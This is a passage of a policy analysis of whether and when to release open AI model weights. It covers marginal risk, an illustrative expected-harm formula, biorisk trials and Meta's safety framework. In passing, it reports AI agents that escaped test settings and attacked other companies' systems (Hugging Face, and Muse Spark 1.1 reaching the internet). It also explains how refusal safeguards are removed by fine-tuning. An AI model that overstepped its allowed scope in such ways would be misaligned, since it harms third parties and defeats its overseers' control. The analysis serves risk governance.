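A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* imagines three developers who each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever builds it first has only a 10 per cent chance of making it safe. The total chance of catastrophe is about 89 per cent. With only two developers it would be about 86 per cent, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

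The third developer can truthfully say its own contribution is small, but a government that could restrain all three should care about the 89 per cent. Marginal risk is therefore a better guide for a developer or small country that must take everyone else's behaviour as given than for governments that could agree on common rules. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might otherwise behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

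European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art, according to Williams and colleagues. Regulators can apply that rule repeatedly without the accepted level of risk drifting upward. The rule would be very strict for AI, though, since almost any open-weight model with new hacking skills would fail.

Dropping marginal risk altogether would be a mistake, because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is even harder to estimate. Williams and colleagues criticize the marginal-risk approach but still call it generally sensible. A regulator could ask the developer to compare the release with the models available today and with those available at a fixed date, such as the end of 2023. The first comparison would show what the release adds, and the second would show how far total risk had risen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*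 (2026) finds that developers currently use a variety of baselines, which could let absolute risk rise undetected.

### Whether access helps defenders or attackers more

The signatories of the July letter argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. Their best example is the break-in at Hugging Face that month. Hosted models refused to analyse the attack, so the response team used the open-weight GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, the attacker data and the credentials in the records stayed on its systems.

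Open weights also don't appear to have caused the attack. When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know which model was behind the attack. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* later reported that researchers at OpenAI had accidentally let an agent attack Hugging Face while testing one of their own systems. If so, a ban on releasing weights would have kept GLM-5.2 from the defenders without stopping the attacker.

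Hugging Face itself drew a narrower lesson, advising other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Hosts could also give vetted security teams a version that doesn't refuse such work, but the teams would still have to send their data to another company.

The incident is a stronger argument for keeping GLM-5.2 available than for releasing a more dangerous model. Benefits, like risks, should be measured against what existing models already make possible. Defenders who can already run GLM-5.2 gain from the next open-weight model only if it does something useful that GLM-5.2 can't.

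Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website three days after the letter's date. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely misusers.

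Amodei disagreed with the letter on safety. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and his main example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He thinks the American programme to develop Covid vaccines showed that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case.

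He slightly overstated the signatories' position when he objected to the idea that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more. They claimed only that defenders need comparable models if attackers have them. That claim is reasonable when attackers already have such models, but it is a poor reason for a release that would give attackers the capability in the first place.

Much of the disagreement about biology is over how hard the physical work will remain. The Wilson Center expects laboratories, materials and practical skill to keep stopping most people even with a model's help, in which case an open release would add little harm. Amodei worries that a good enough model could guide someone past those obstacles, and then the added harm could be catastrophic. Broad access is more promising for software, because a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it before anyone exploits it.

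Amodei would settle such questions by requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while exempting less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Tests are clearly better than assumptions, but a test of the model alone can't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. It can measure how well the model finds software flaws or explains laboratory work, but not how many attackers lack a substitute for it or how fast defenders can respond. When those facts remain uncertain, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

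### The charge of commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released an open one, so critics distrust its position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition".

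In the most specific version of the charge, Provos argues that Anthropic already pays for evaluators, lawyers and safety teams, so a law that made such staff necessary for a release would turn an existing cost into a barrier against cheaper rivals such as GLM-5.2.

The size of this barrier depends on how a government designs the rule. Even a seven-figure test would cost little compared with developing a leading model, and Amodei would exempt smaller developers. Delay could be more damaging. If approval took six months, a cheap open-weight model might be out of date before anyone could use it, and closed labs would keep its potential customers in the meantime.

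The companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them computers. Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in opposing open models, but OpenAI signed the letter within days of its publication. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed after their absence had become the main story. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) asks whether such support is genuine.

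This is a reason not to let any of these companies make the comparison alone, though it doesn't show whether a particular model would add much harm. A developer can choose a baseline that favours its own model, and a rival can exaggerate the danger. Özcan and colleagues raise this problem with gpt-oss. Outsiders reviewed some of the testing, but OpenAI decided under its own framework, with no external oversight, that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available.

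## A release decision worked through in numbers

Policymakers deciding on a release have to weigh the harm it would add against its benefits. Supporters of the four views estimate that harm differently, and a simple formula makes it easier to see where they disagree. The model in this example is invented and the figures are illustrative, so they are no guide to any real release.

### The rule

A developer may release the weights if:

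B > p × m × (1 − r) × H

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value | Value needed for release, with the others unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit of the release | 10 | Above 14 |
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous once someone alters it | 0.05 | Below 0.036 |
| H | Harm if it is dangerous | 1,000 | Below 714 |
| m | Share of that harm not already possible without the release | 0.4 | Below 0.29 |
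| r | Share of the added harm that the safeguard still prevents | 0.3 | Above 0.5 |

With the example values, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 14. That is more than 10, so the developer has to withhold the weights. A better safeguard could change the decision only if it prevented more than half of the added harm.

Now suppose existing models already make 90 per cent of the harm possible, so m is 0.1. The expected harm is then 5 even with no safeguard, and the developer can release the weights whatever the value of r.

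In general, a safeguard can change the decision only if p × m × H exceeds B. When it does, r must be greater than 1 − B/(p × m × H). This threshold rises quickly as models become more dangerous. If p were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the safeguard would have to prevent more than 95 per cent of the harm.

m is easy to underestimate because the rule uses its value for the case where the model turns out to be dangerous. A model that is more dangerous than expected is probably also further ahead of existing models. If m were 0.8 in that case, the expected harm would be 28.

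### Which quantity each view disputes

Supporters of the strict view set r to zero, which raises the expected harm to 20, so the weights stay private. Many of them would also ignore m, which would raise the expected harm to 50.

People who give credit for tested tamper resistance would let r depend on the test results. If tests show that a safeguard stops only attackers who account for 10 per cent of the harm, the expected harm is 18. If it stops attackers who account for 60 per cent, the expected harm is 8 and the developer can publish.

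People who would require safeguards even though users can remove them measure r by how many users the safeguards deter. If safeguards prevent 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, as Commey assumes, and opportunists account for a tenth of the harm, r is only 0.062 and the expected harm is 18.8. Deterring opportunists could justify the release only if they accounted for more than 80 per cent of the harm.

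Supporters of free release mainly dispute m and p. They might put m at 0.1 because similar help is available elsewhere, or p at 0.02 because they doubt that text from a model is enough to cause a catastrophe. Either change alone is enough to justify release, even with r at zero.

| Position | Change to the example | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards earn no credit | r = 0 | 20 | Withhold |
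| Credit for tested tamper resistance, weak result | r = 0.1 | 18 | Withhold |
| Credit for tested tamper resistance, strong result | r = 0.6 | 8 | Release |
| Credit for deterring opportunists | r = 0.062 | 18.8 | Withhold |
| Little added harm | m = 0.1, r = 0 | 5 | Release |
| Little danger | p = 0.02, r = 0 | 8 | Release |

Supporters of the strict view and supporters of free release can agree that a safeguard is worthless and still reach opposite decisions, so refusal rates are often the wrong quantity for them to argue about.

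### What is known about p and H

Worst-case testing is the main source of evidence on p, and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the fullest public example. But a high score on biology questions doesn't prove that a novice could carry out the work. Experiments with people come closer to showing whether a novice could.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran such an experiment with 153 novices over eight weeks in 2025. Half had only the internet, and half also had language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The novices attempted three core laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. About five people (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only group completed all three, compared with about four (5.2 per cent) in the group that also had the models. The models clearly didn't transform the novices' abilities, but so few people succeeded that the trial can't rule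 out a substantial effect. It also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared these results with predictions from 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong forecasting record. The median forecaster had expected 27 per cent of the group with models to succeed. Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Expert opinion is therefore an unreliable basis for estimating p, and could put it too high or too low. The best evidence would be a larger trial using the model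 being considered for release, after skilled testers had removed its safeguards and trained it for harm.

Estimating H requires estimating the consequences of a capability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for one scenario, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. It multiplies the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths that would follow.

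Righetti then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti valued the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. If each unit in the invented example were worth $100 million, H would equal one year of this harm and B would be $1 billion.

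These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent interval for yearly deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers gave a lower median of 8,000, with an interval from 550 to 250,000. No ethical experiment could measure H directly, but better data on how many people want to cause an epidemic and tests of how often DNA suppliers catch suspicious orders would narrow the range.

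Righetti has already subtracted the risk that exists without AI help. To avoid double counting, an analyst who borrows such a figure should use m to account only for the help that other AI models provide.

### What is known about m, r and B

The evidence on m comes from comparing the model with other models that are already available. Researchers could improve this evidence by giving the other models the same hostile training, which Wallace and colleagues did not do. Researchers could also find out how many attackers know about the other models and can use them.

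The analyst also has to count harm and benefit over the same period. Suppose the benefit of 10 and the harm of 14 cover three years, but a rival will publish an equivalent model in six months anyway. The release then adds only about six months of each, or 1.7 of benefit and 2.3 of harm, so the harm is still greater. An analyst who shortened the period only for harm would compare 2.3 with 10 and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe to publish.

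To estimate r, a regulator needs to know how much work a safeguard adds for attackers and how many of them would give up because of it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate both for hosted models. Testers record how long it takes them to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer combines these times with experts' estimates of how long a harmful project takes and how long novices would persist with one.

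The method can be adapted to open weights. In a hypothetical case, 100 people each have a harmful project that would take three weeks with an unrestricted model. Sixty of them would give up after a month, 30 after three months and 10 after a year. A safeguard that adds two months of work stops the first 60, so r is 0.6 if everyone is equally dangerous. Once somebody posts a copy with the safeguard removed, the safeguard adds only an afternoon of searching, and r falls to about zero.

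This is why r is so uncertain for open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with GLM's developer Z.ai, recommends reporting a wider range for the remaining risk of an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Repeated attacks by a separate team would narrow the range. Researchers would also need to know how many would-be attackers look for altered copies. They can't learn this from download counts, because most people who download an uncensored model have no plan to cause a catastrophe.

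In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, up from 0.3 per cent. A package of precautions lowered the estimate to 0.4 per cent, removing almost 90 per cent of the increase. That figure can't be used for r because the package required frontier weights to stay closed, so it is no evidence about a safeguard in a published model. The package also included screening of customers and orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA, which belongs in H because it affects attackers whichever model they use.

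B has received the least attention. Surveys of users could show what they would do without the new weights and how much the difference is worth to them. Total downloads are a poor measure of B because many users would have managed nearly as well with an older open-weight model.

Where data are missing, analysts usually ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a structured procedure in which each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval. The intervals cover the experts' uncertainty only if the risk model is sound. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that groups of human experts disagree with one another and that nobody has solved the problem of checking their estimates against real outcomes.

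Modest disagreements about the inputs multiply into a large disagreement about expected harm. If p could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2, m from 0.1 to 0.8 and r from 0 to 0.6, the expected harm in the example could be anywhere from 0.4 to 160. A regulator can't reach a firm decision from ranges this wide, but can use the rule to help decide what to measure next.

### Waiting three months for a test

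So far the only choices have been to publish now or never, but a developer can also wait. Waiting is valuable when a release is permanent and better evidence is coming. Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) makes the general argument that when regulators know little about an irreversible harm, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

Suppose a test three months from now will show whether the altered model is dangerous. The benefit builds up evenly over two and a half years, so the delay reduces it by a tenth, from 10 to 9. If the test is perfect, there is a 95 per cent chance that the developer learns the model is safe and publishes it, and a 5 per cent chance that it learns the model is dangerous and withholds it. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 9 ≈ 8.6, compared with −4 for publishing now and 0 for never publishing.

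Real tests are sometimes wrong. The table shows benefit minus expected harm, assuming that an imperfect test wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe models and that the developer follows the result.

| Choice | m = 0.4 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −4.0 | 6.5 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Wait for a test that misses 20% of dangerous models | 5.0 | 7.1 |
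| Wait for a test that misses 50% of dangerous models | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| Wait three months with no test, then choose | 0 | 5.5 |

In the column for m = 0.1, the simple rule allows release whatever r is, yet the developer does better by waiting for a reasonably good test. Passing the rule means only that publishing is better than never publishing. A poor test isn't worth the delay, and delaying without any test only loses benefits.

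Testing need not delay release indefinitely, because each further delay must be expected to prevent more harm than the benefit it gives up. With m at 0.4 and a test that misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, a second independent test would still be worth three more months after the model passed the first. A third would not, because the remaining danger would be too small to justify losing another unit of benefit. In practice, repeated tests often miss the same dangerous models, so a second one would add less than this calculation assumes.

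Real evidence also tends to move opinion less than the example implies. After the Active Site results, the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If p in the example fell by the same proportion, the expected harm would drop from 14 to 9.3. That is less than the original benefit of 10 but more than the 9 left after the delay, so the developer would still have to withhold the weights after waiting three months. A bad result would probably have changed the forecast more. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found that 25 per cent of people with AI succeeded and only 5 per cent of those without, the median forecast was 0.7 per cent.

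A developer can learn in other ways during the delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which requires using a technology more widely, from learning by waiting, which only takes time. Learning by doing is risky when nobody can reverse the expansion, and learning by waiting delays the benefits. They prove that when a regulator doesn't know how a company learns or what it wants, capping how fast a technology can expand, and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case result.

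A gradual limit is hard to apply to publishing weights, because publication takes a model from controlled to unlimited use in one step. The developer can partly address this by hosting the model first and learning from real customers. But hosting can't replace worst-case testing, because few attackers will reveal what they could do with altered weights while the weights are private.

Defenders can use the delay too. In Commey's equations, the chance that selected defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is:

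μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the delay in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so a three-month delay gives defenders a 42 per cent chance of deploying protection before attackers find substitutes. Even if protection halved the harm, the expected harm in the invented example would fall from 14 to about 11, still above the remaining benefit of 9. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers are quick (λ = 4), a one-year delay gives defenders an 11 per cent chance.

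Three months is long by current standards. Commey records that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, while the weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were released on the day the models were announced. However, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days in 2019. Three months would be enough time for an eight-week laboratory trial if the researchers had recruited their volunteers beforehand.

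### When an average hides a catastrophe

H is an average, and the 1,000 in the example could come from a 99 per cent chance of 100 units of harm and a 1 per cent chance of 90,100. About 90 per cent of the expected harm would then come from the rare case. An analyst who left that case out because nothing like it had ever happened would put H at 100 and the expected harm at 1.4, and would approve the release. An analyst who put its probability at 2 per cent would get an expected harm of about 27.

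Righetti's central estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is a median, but the rule uses the mean. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, an interval as wide as Righetti's implies a mean about four times the median. A regulator who used the median would therefore understate H by a factor of about four and, in the example, calculate an expected harm of 14 instead of about 56.

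Even in a correct average, a certain loss of 14 counts the same as a tiny chance of losing everything. Sunstein argues for special precautions against worst cases, partly because people don't appreciate the expected harm from truly catastrophic losses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends careful cost-benefit analysis of weight releases in general, but calls it irresponsible to release any model that can create weapons of mass destruction. This in effect adds a second condition to the rule, that the chance of a catastrophe must stay below a fixed limit however large B is.

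Even with a limit, the regulator has to estimate a very small probability, and a strict limit could block a model that would help prevent other catastrophes, for instance by speeding up vaccine research. Because a separate limit on each release lets the total risk grow, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first settling on a stable level of tolerable risk.

### Who benefits and who is harmed

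The rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, but only some of them fall on the developer. Suppose the developer receives 6 of the 10 units of benefit, through sales and reputation, and would bear 5 per cent of any harm. By its own calculation, it gains 6 − 0.05 × 14 = 5.3 units from a release that does society 4 units more harm than good. It would have to bear about 43 per cent of the harm before the release stopped benefiting it.

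Developers can also be too cautious from society's point of view. Commey points out that a company with a closed model keeps its subscription income whether or not secrecy improves security, and may prefer more restriction than the public interest requires.

Governments face a similar problem. A government that expects its country to receive half of the benefits and 5 per cent of the worldwide harm would compare a benefit of 5 with a harm of 0.7 and approve the release. People in other countries would bear most of the risk without having a say in the decision.

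Withholding the weights also harms some groups, such as clinics with confidential records and speakers of minority languages. Regulators can count those losses in B, but the rule doesn't determine how to weigh a small, likely loss for these groups against a small chance that many other people die. That is a political judgement, and regulators should make it openly instead of hiding it in the value of H.

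## What company safety frameworks require before release

The developer usually decides whether to release the weights, even though it may gain more from publication and bear less of the harm than society does. Many developers have published safety frameworks that set out how they will make such decisions. These became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Zhang describes the frameworks as sets of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a level of dangerous ability that the company defined in advance, called a capability threshold, the company must take certain precautions. At a lower threshold, the company might restrict the model to verified users. At a higher one, it might withhold the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of the model's hacking skills.

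Capability thresholds work only if tests can show whether a model has crossed them, and increasingly they can't. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A company that publishes weights has to resolve such doubts before release, so its framework needs a rule for inconclusive tests.

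### Meta's thresholds

Meta publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed, and it applies one framework to both. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took its current form in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer direct or shut down. For each danger, Meta lists threat scenarios, such as a small group with little skill making a known biological weapon. It then gives the model one of three ratings:

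| Rating | Meaning | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploy it |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy it only if tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing the model further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and no safeguard would work in the planned setting | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable, and deploy only on the same condition as for High |

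"Substantially contribute" means that the model is a material factor in the outcome, and "uniquely enable" means that it is the essential one.

Meta rates a model by its risk before safeguards, and typically tests a version that has none. It then adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk to determine whether it can deploy the model. Keeping the assessments separate should prevent Meta from counting the same refusals twice.

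For a model rated Moderate or lower, this amounts to the strict view, because Meta has found that the model isn't dangerous enough to withhold even with its safeguards off. For a model rated High, the decision depends on how much Meta relies on safeguards that users can remove.

### How the tests change for open weights

Meta adjusts its tests to what an adversary could do with each kind of access. For a hosted model, it assumes a competent adversary who can send any prompt, including the latest jailbreaks. For an open-weight release, it assumes the adversary can also train the model further. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it commits to training the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most the model could do. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss.

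The cybersecurity rules are the most specific. Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and counts a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and stops testing. Further testing is easy to trigger. If attempts were independent and puzzles equally hard, a model that solved a puzzle only 13 per cent of the time would reach 75 per cent over ten tries, since 1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75.

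A model that reaches the trigger in any category moves on to realistic tests. Until those are finished, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not deploy it. This is a good rule for inconclusive evidence because it delays release while the risk is in doubt. The model keeps the High rating if, for example, it breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or if it produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

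Meta sets no minimum budget, number of training steps or skill level for its testers' retraining attempts, so a brief attempt and a seven-figure one could both satisfy the framework. The company promises to report the time and resources its testers used, but outsiders could judge the effort only after the report is published.

### Which safeguards could bring a High rating down

Taken literally, the assumption that an adversary can retrain the model rules out most safeguards for open weights. Such an adversary can remove trained refusal with little compute, so refusal can't lower a model's rating from High to moderate. Filtering the training data might lower the rating if the model's dangerous skill stayed low even after an adversary retrained it.

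Many of the safeguards Meta lists work only on a hosted model. For cybersecurity, these include conversation filters, usage limits, identity checks and abuse monitoring. Meta would also consider giving defenders special access to a model with strong hacking skills, which makes little sense once everyone can download it. For loss of control, the planned safeguards are largely ways to detect bad behaviour and keep models easy to monitor.

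Meta's biology example is much weaker than its general rule. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse questions that could help someone develop biological weapons, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time. Under a typical set of adversarial attacks, the minimum falls to 40 per cent. An attacker who got an unsafe answer 60 per cent of the time would have about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.4³) of succeeding at least once in three tries. The real figure could be lower, since a model may refuse the worst questions every time.

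The example is even weaker for open weights unless the attacks tested include retraining. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them where the planned deployment increases the risk, but a higher refusal rate would not help against someone who alters the weights. Meta could fix this by requiring safeguards for open weights to pass the same test after hostile fine-tuning.

### Whether a rival's release lowers the bar

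OpenAI cited the abilities of other open-weight models as one of its two reasons for publishing gpt-oss. Meta's framework has no explicit clause that relaxes its requirements when a competitor releases something similar. It covers only outcomes that people could not already bring about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", and its cyber scenarios compare an attack's cost or time with what would be possible without frontier AI. Because both baselines exclude such AI, a dangerous release from another company would not make Meta's own model look safer.

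Meta uses uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. The comparison group has a post-AI baseline of textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose 10 per cent of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with the internet alone, 30 per cent with an existing open-weight model, and 32 per cent with Meta's new one. The new model adds 22 percentage points over the internet alone, but only two over the existing model.

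Meta could therefore rate the same model High or moderate depending on which comparison it gave more weight, and the framework has no rule for weighing them. Meta also assesses comparable models, including other companies', and promises to publish the results alongside its own, which would at least let readers see how a rival's release had affected the decision.

The previous version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, depended more on what rivals had built. It applied only to models that would "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so it excluded a model that merely equalled the best existing one, however dangerous both were. The 2026 version also covers any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.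 These additions close a serious gap, because open-weight developers often match the most advanced models some months later.

### Muse Spark, from closed model to open weights

Meta began the year with a closed model, Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* assessed the model as likely to reach High in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta added several layers of protection, reported very strong refusal of hazardous requests, and released the model inside its own assistant, Meta AI. A later version that coordinates several agents kept the same ratings, according to the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*.

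Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, when Meta also offered it to outside developers through an API. This was the model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy notes that Meta disclosed the incident on 5 August, nearly four weeks after the API opened. If Meta had published the weights the day the API opened, people would have been downloading them all that time without knowing about the incident.

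On 10 August, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had released the weights of a less powerful model, Muse Glimmer, and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. By then it had a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3. In early September, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of that version, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

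Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be open, and that it evaluated the model for the most severe risks. Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and states that the model met the thresholds for release.

That statement could mean that Meta found Muse Spark 1.2 to be only a moderate risk even after hostile training, in which case the extra safety training hardly mattered for catastrophic misuse. It could also mean that Meta rated the model High, as it probably did the first Muse Spark in biology, and then concluded that safeguards reduced the risk enough. The second case would be much harder to justify, because safety training applied late in development is the kind of safeguard that people have removed most easily.

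The announcement contains no figures that would settle this and refers readers to the model card for detailed results. A regulator should look for the model's score with refusals removed, its score after training in the dangerous subject, and how much effort went into that training.

Meta made the model easy to alter, as open-weight developers normally do. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools, available from the first day, for fine-tuning the model and for training it further with reinforcement learning. These tools are useful to hospitals and software firms, but they would also save an adversary some engineering. Meta optimised the 816-billion-parameter model to run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so some users won't need a cloud company to run it. Fine-tuning it would usually need far more powerful equipment.

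The order of publication is a bigger concern. The April framework requires Meta to promptly update a model's safety report when the model moves from closed deployment to open release. Meta published the weights with a model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon". Meta may still have met its own requirement, because "promptly" and "in a timely manner" set no deadline. But outside experts could not use the full report to argue against the release before the weights were out. Publishing the report two weeks before the weights would have been a small burden for Meta.

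*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on AI, cited security and performance as reasons for keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. This is consistent with a policy of publishing weights only for models less capable than the frontier, but also with a commercial interest in keeping the best product. Unless Meta publishes Muse Wonder's rating and the result of a test for open release, outsiders can't tell whether the framework affected the decision.

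### What other open-weight developers disclose

Three well-documented cases differ most in how developers tested for changes to the weights:

| | Meta's framework, April 2026 | OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, 2025 | Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger measured without safeguards | Yes, typically | Yes | Partly, by comparing versions with and without filtered security material |
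| Testing against changes to the weights | Required, with no minimum effort | Done, with an assumed seven-figure budget | No published figure for restoring the filtered skill |
| Role of rivals' models | No explicit clause, and two conflicting baselines | One of two reasons for release | Aimed not to extend the cyber frontier |
| Who decides | Meta executives | OpenAI, with outside advice on the tests | Moonshot |

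Moonshot defines its aim by comparison with rivals' models, which Meta's pre-AI baseline would not allow. However, Moonshot published an unflattering measurement of its filter. Meta announced its open weights the same year, and the announcement itself included no test scores.

Z.ai deserves some credit for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights, although most of the controls it described protect only the hosted service. The most relevant Chinese framework is the one Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, but it is a set of recommendations, so a regulator would still need to see how Z.ai applied it to a particular release.

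DeepSeek and Alibaba published no tampering tests comparable to OpenAI's for their 2025 releases, and Chinese regulation did not fill this gap at the time. Özcan and colleagues explained in July 2025 that China's 2023 rules for generative AI covered both open and closed models, but focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing for dangerous abilities.

Weak disclosure also occurs outside China. Özcan and colleagues noted that the French developer Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, without further capability testing. They warned that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. A careful company's framework therefore limits the total danger only if other companies have similar rules or much weaker models.

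### How far a company is bound by its own text

In April 2026, Meta changed its response to a High rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its response to a Critical rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", according to its change log. Meta can now proceed at any rating if it can show that its safeguards work well enough.

The timing invites suspicion because Meta changed a rule that might have blocked a product just as the product arrived. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework on 8 April together with the safety report for the first Muse Spark, the model that was likely to be High before safeguards.

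But the same revision made it easier for a model to be rated High. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, but now a substantial contribution is enough. Muse Spark might not have been rated High under the old test. The revision is arguably an improvement for hosted models, because it catches more dangers and then requires working safeguards, but for open weights it replaces a flat prohibition with a judgement about safeguards, the one companies have the strongest motive to get wrong.

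Meta's earlier practice gives another reason for caution. Özcan and colleagues found that in 2025 Meta published the weights of its most advanced model series without any public assessment against the framework it had adopted that February. That version of the framework did not commit Meta to disclose anything, so Meta broke no promise. The 2026 version requires Meta to publish a report for each frontier release, including the reasons for the decision, though Meta may remove trade secrets.

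Meta enforces its framework internally, and nobody outside the company has to approve a release of model weights. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, can approve a deployment. An internal governance team checks compliance, and the board oversees it. Employees can report violations anonymously and are protected against retaliation, but their reports ultimately go to the governance team and the same two executives.

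The framework's wording also gives Meta discretion. The refusal figures are examples, the loss-of-control thresholds are "subject to revision", and at the Critical level Meta promises to secure the weights only as far as is "commercially practicable". In October, Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds of a differently named framework, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so the April text may not be the exact version the company applied. A regulator who wants to rely on a company's framework should therefore ask for the version in force on the day of the decision, and for notice of any later change before the next release.

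Some flexibility is reasonable because tests go out of date quickly and a fixed threshold can become meaningless within a year. Published frameworks also have some influence even when nobody can enforce them. Employees can use them to decide what to object to, and outsiders can compare a company's promises with its releases, as Özcan and colleagues did. But Zhang concludes that the frameworks' effect in practice is largely untested and that nobody knows whether companies would follow them under pressure. The hardest test would come if a finished, commercially valuable open-weight model failed its evaluation just as a competitor released a similar one.

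## How the EU AI Act treats removable safeguards

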